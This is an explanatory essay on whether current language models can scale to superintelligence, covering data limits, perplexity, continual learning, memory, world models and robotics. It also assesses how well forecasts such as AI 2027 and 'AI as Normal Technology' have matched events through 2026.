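Larger models need more text. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so if computing power grows fourfold each year, the data doubles each year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that year that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Training data would reach that amount after between four and five doublings, around 2028. Epoch's own range was 2026 to 2032.

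Developers can get more out of the text they have. Training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on new text, and better selection helps a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The proportions may differ in leading models, because the largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute and the test questions were fairly easy.

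Models can also produce their own data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage of human text relatively smoothly by training on what agents do in simulations and in the real world. This works best in fields such as chess, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and AI is already strongest. Without a reliable check, a model may learn its own mistakes, as R-Zero did.

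### Perplexity as a yardstick

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that pretraining has not stalled. They measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model might assign "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.25 is 1.39. The average of this quantity over N tokens is the log-perplexity, the same thing as the loss:

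log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this number tracks something fundamental. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file needs fewer bits for words that the reader could have guessed, and compressing text well requires finding the patterns behind it. To predict the next line of a program, for example, it helps to know what the program does. Pachocki gives these values, to which the last column adds the corresponding typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token:

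| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR analysts Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the recent pace and would take more than three years at the earlier one.

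The test data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures reflect performance on code more than on language in general. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend comes from how performance was measured. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the dataset is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can alter the score.

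Perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models went from answering questions to completing tasks that take people hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that one kind of scaling took over while another was slow. But the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Even if perplexity keeps falling smoothly, that trend can't be used to predict whether models will gain continual learning or good judgement.

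Pachocki nevertheless proposed perplexity as a basis for limits that AI companies would share. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and who would check.

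On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit based on loss, however, would leave out reinforcement learning, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica mentions the further problem that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train.

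Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models are similar, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a rough estimate is that a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the pace of progress.

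### Continual learning and the notes file

Critics most often cite continual learning as the missing part. A released model could be trained a little more after each task, but changes that improve one skill can damage others because the same parameters store everything the model knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that present models at work are in much the same position as beginners trying to learn the saxophone from written notes. He imagined a teacher whose pupils each leave after one mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next beginner reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes get, no beginner learns to play from them, because the skill comes from practice.

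Long context is one substitute. The model keeps everything from earlier sessions in its context and can adjust its behaviour accordingly, which is real but temporary learning. Someone who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in 20 working days, and a context a hundred times as long in about eight years. Long contexts may also hurt performance. In Lyu and colleagues' long coding runs, lone agents seemed to fall behind partly because their conversations had grown so long.

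Notes do better. In the 2026 comparison of self-improvement methods, one short page of notes raised average accuracy by almost five points. The page passes the retention test, but the model itself hasn't changed, so removing the page would remove the gain. Notes therefore work around the missing part without supplying it. Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiment comes closer to supplying it, but each session started again from the original weights.

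A workaround such as keeping notes might still be enough, because the strict definition of superintelligence concerns results, not where a system stores what it learns. Developers can also train each new model on records of its predecessors' work, so that the models learn every few months, though not every day. The critics' case is strongest for skills that people can't put into words and for knowledge that only one workplace has. A company could test their case by giving the same 1,000 tasks to a new employee and to an agent that keeps notes. If the agent stopped improving after the first 50 tasks while the employee was still improving at the end, the notes would not be an adequate substitute for learning on the job.

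### Lasting memory

Memory is a narrower requirement than learning, since it means recalling particular facts and events. Storing them is easy. A scaffold can save every conversation, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of a new question.

Deciding what to keep is harder. In the comparison of self-improvement methods, storing strategies from past tasks was no better than having no memory, while the single page of notes helped. Stronger models also seem to make better use of what they write, as Claude Fable 5 did at Slay the Spire. External storage therefore gives models a basic form of memory, and what remains is choosing what to store, which they are getting better at. Of the parts that might be missing, memory is the least likely to be one that scale can't supply.

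### Models of the world

A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action. A system with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of several sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends best. LeCun argues that text alone won't produce an adequate model of the physical world. He favours systems that learn from video and predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out unnecessary details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

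Networks that learn only from sequences can form some kind of world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered the representation, the network's choice of moves changed to match. But these world models can be brittle. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on New York taxi routes, and it gave valid directions almost every time. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, because it had not learned a coherent map.

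LeCun's approach has had modest success. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It picked up unfamiliar objects in new places and put them where they belonged in 65% to 80% of attempts.

A 2026 result favours the view that the present kind of model can go all the way. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays small games without instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. A language model can evidently build a working model of an unfamiliar world when the world is simple and the model can keep its conclusions in writing. This result may not extend to a kitchen or a chemistry laboratory, which has far more states than a small game, including many that the agent can't see.

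### Acting in the physical world

Robots need data that the web doesn't contain, such as how hard to grip an egg. They also have to correct their movements many times a second, while a language model may take several seconds to reason. Physical practice is also slow, since a robot that tries something once a minute, day and night, makes only about half a million attempts a year.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in tests with simulated robots, more than double its predecessor's score. This is good evidence of transfer, since the same model also writes software and reads charts. A simulator can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but it leaves out some of the friction, wear and clutter that make real objects difficult to handle, so the result shows progress only in simulation. Specialised robots have improved too. McGrew spent part of 2016 teaching a robot to play checkers, which was far from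 any commercial use, and now cites Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots fold laundry.

It is unclear how much a superintelligence would need a body. Pachocki expects agents to affect much of the world directly through computer systems, and they could ask people to carry out experiments. These workarounds would be slow where discovery depends on handling materials. But if a system designed experiments better than every research institute, it would be hard to argue that it wasn't superintelligent just because people had to carry them out.

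### If the road is wrong

If the critics are right and superintelligence needs a design quite unlike today's models, better coding agents could still help researchers build it sooner. The agents would not be part of that design, just as Deep Blue's chess knowledge was not part of AlphaZero. But a team that wanted to test LeCun's video-based systems or Sutton's lifelong learners would need software, simulators and experiments, and agents built on language models can already help with all of those.

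The success of language models could also delay the right approach if it draws in chips, money and researchers that other approaches need. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the search consists of work that agents do well. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it concerns progress with the present kind of model.

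Finding a new design takes research judgement, because a new approach often does worse than the old one at first. For years, neural networks lost to hand-designed methods at recognising images. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the main competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. An agent that judged approaches by their benchmark scores would have dropped neural networks long before then, as most human researchers did. In Epoch's InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5.1 ran several negative experiments and gave up on a method that works, even though it was given the idea and only had to implement it.

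People can supply the judgement for now and let agents do the rest, which would speed up the search for a new design without making it automatic. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give models that judgement. If they can, agents may find any other missing parts themselves, and it will matter much less whether developers started with the right kind of model. If they can't, judgement is one of the missing parts, and the search will be limited by how fast people can think of promising ideas and recognise the ones worth keeping.

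## How well have forecasts of the precursors done?

Calling a development a precursor is a prediction about what comes next. That prediction is more credible if people named the development in advance, it arrived roughly on time, and what they expected to follow it did. Since 2025, forecasters have published enough dates and numbers to test such predictions.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the project. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research, so each milestone helps it reach the next:

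| Milestone | What AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Make substantial changes to code from brief instructions, though unreliably | 2025 |
| Superhuman coder | Do all the programming that AI research needs | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the research as well, including choosing experiments | Later in 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Outdo people at virtually every mental task | Around the end of 2027 |

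The second milestone is very demanding. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a supplement to the scenario, requires a company to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The project now usually forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which a company has reached when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

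AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for a superhuman coder, but thought a later date more likely overall. For example, if an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event happens later. The supplement gives median dates of 2028 and 2030 from its authors and 2033 from a group of professional forecasters. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, also acknowledges that its wilder details are very unlikely to happen exactly as written. A delay of a year or two would therefore not refute the forecast. Comparing the pace of events with the scenario's is a more useful test.

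### Ahead or behind?

The AI Futures Project compares actual progress with its AI 2027 scenario using a "pace of progress". If the scenario expects something to take six months and it takes eight, the pace is 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found an overall pace of about 65%. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

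Individual results varied widely. The authors had expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors first averaged within each category. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

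People who agree on the facts can describe them differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events forecast to happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of "weeks, not months". A commenter replied that August was only four months after the forecast was published, so progress was 20% to 25% slower than projected. At that rate, the delay would grow to about eight months or more by the end of 2027.

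By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It had also stopped counting some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from leaving out a known failure. The project acknowledged several misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened. The scenario's OpenBrain also has better security than any real AI company, and its public cares more about AI than surveys suggest the real public does. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind held up well, since the actual gap was about seven.

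Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were ahead of the scenario on its most important measure, how much AI speeds up overall progress. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, and calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario does not reach that level until five months later.

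In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Because software is only one source of progress, that speed-up would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, given the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

The five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds. The low end of METR's range is an acceleration of 1.3 times, with AI causing 80% of the gain. AI's contribution would then be a factor of only about 1.24, which is behind the scenario. In August, the same authors rated AI's help with research much further behind the scenario than most other measures. The largest change between that rating and the five-month estimate was METR's report on one company.

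The result surprised the authors too. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The result supports their claim that coding agents would lead to faster research, but it counts against the model they were using to predict when that would happen. No company has yet reached the second milestone, a superhuman coder.

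### Who underestimated AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

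| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

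Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. One reason is that Todd treated a rise from 10% to 12% as similar to one from 2% to 4%. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, linear growth would take it to 8% after another year, while continued doubling would take it to 16%.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, about 28 years early, with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

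Some forecasts have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the leading companies, may also prove too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a much harsher verdict than Todd. It had settled five public predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

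Five cases are too few for a success rate, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction was too early and too broad, but not far off for Anthropic. That fits Todd's finding that company leaders get the direction right and the date slightly wrong.

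The successes in Todd's review are also less independent than they look, because better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming and bring in more revenue. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and often chose a forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Someone who bet on the fast trend would have done well on nearly every question without understanding what caused the trend.

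A longer record helps a little with this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI, and much of it came true, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy that year rather than in 2025. However, the writer of that account co-authored *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo is one of many people who have made predictions about AI, some of whom would have done well by luck.

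Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" also forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essays' main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

### The case for a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is usually slow. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take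 decades too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

On this view, benchmark scores can rise very fast while the economy changes slowly, so the forecasts Todd reviewed mostly don't test it. Narayanan and Kapoor did make some predictions about ability. They expect AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

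Several findings from 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Todd sees no large effects on GDP or employment so far. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people can't review the code fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this when only one stage of a job speeds up.

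However, adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue is better evidence of use than a benchmark score, because customers pay only for products they think are worth the money, but it doesn't show that the products have made them more productive.

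Slow adoption elsewhere might also do little to delay recursive self-improvement, which needs only a few AI companies to change how they work. Those companies know the tools best, and their researchers work mostly on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has to learn many useful skills from real use, just as developers of self-driving cars had to spend years collecting experience on the road. If so, a company could automate its own research quickly and still be slow to build a system that outperforms experts in every field.

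In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger AGI arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI would probably master most existing benchmarks before long. Rising benchmark scores and modest economic effects in 2026 therefore fit both groups' views.

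### What early successes say about later steps

A correct forecast supports the theory behind it only to the extent that the result was less likely under rival theories. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that coding agents will lead quickly to superintelligence. If the agents were twice as likely to arrive on time under that view as under its rivals, their arrival on time should raise the chance to 33%. It would take several more results like that to make the view very likely.

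Later steps may also depend on different causes. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this point to METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything as one more stage of AI research. Many people who expect slow progress think this step needs something else, such as data from fields outside AI. Faster research at Anthropic is evidence that companies can automate AI research, but it has no bearing on whether other fields will follow, so people who already expected a bottleneck there have no reason to change their view.

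The early steps were also the easiest to check. A forecaster who was right about coding may have understood how well training on checkable tasks would work, but that gives them no special insight into whether AI will learn to choose research projects.

### Current odds of full automation

Forecasters now give very different chances that AI will fully automate AI research. Their milestones are similar but not identical, and the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows progress.

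In May 2026, Clark published one of the most detailed arguments about when a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help. Clark reasons that AI can already do most of the engineering. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve small open models through further training, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

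Clark puts the chance for 2027 at only 30% because research also needs some creativity, and AI had not shown enough of it by May. In one project, a Gemini model attempted about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved 13, of which the mathematicians involved found one interesting. The famous proofs came months later. By Clark's reasoning, they should raise the estimate, but how much depends on whether creativity in mathematics carries over to AI research, where ideas are harder to check.

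Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability for the end of 2028 that is about half of Clark's and almost double its earlier estimate of 15%. It predicts that AI will complete software projects that would take a person years, provided they are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. AI can therefore become able to do extremely long programming tasks well before full automation.

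Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher could well arrive in 2027 but warns that some people are overreacting to METR's report. The table compares these estimates:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model trains its successor alone | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
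| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

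Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. They got mid-2028 by extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work, and most other methods gave dates in between. Much of the data comes from one company over a short period, so the agreement between methods is weaker support for these dates than it seems.

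Their forecasts have also moved a lot, lengthening over 2025 and then shortening again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but estimates that shift by a year or more within months could shift back just as fast.

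Some of these forecasts will soon be easier to judge. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated the probability of this at about 6%. Clark has said that if AI research is not fully automated by the end of 2028, it would mean that the present approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.
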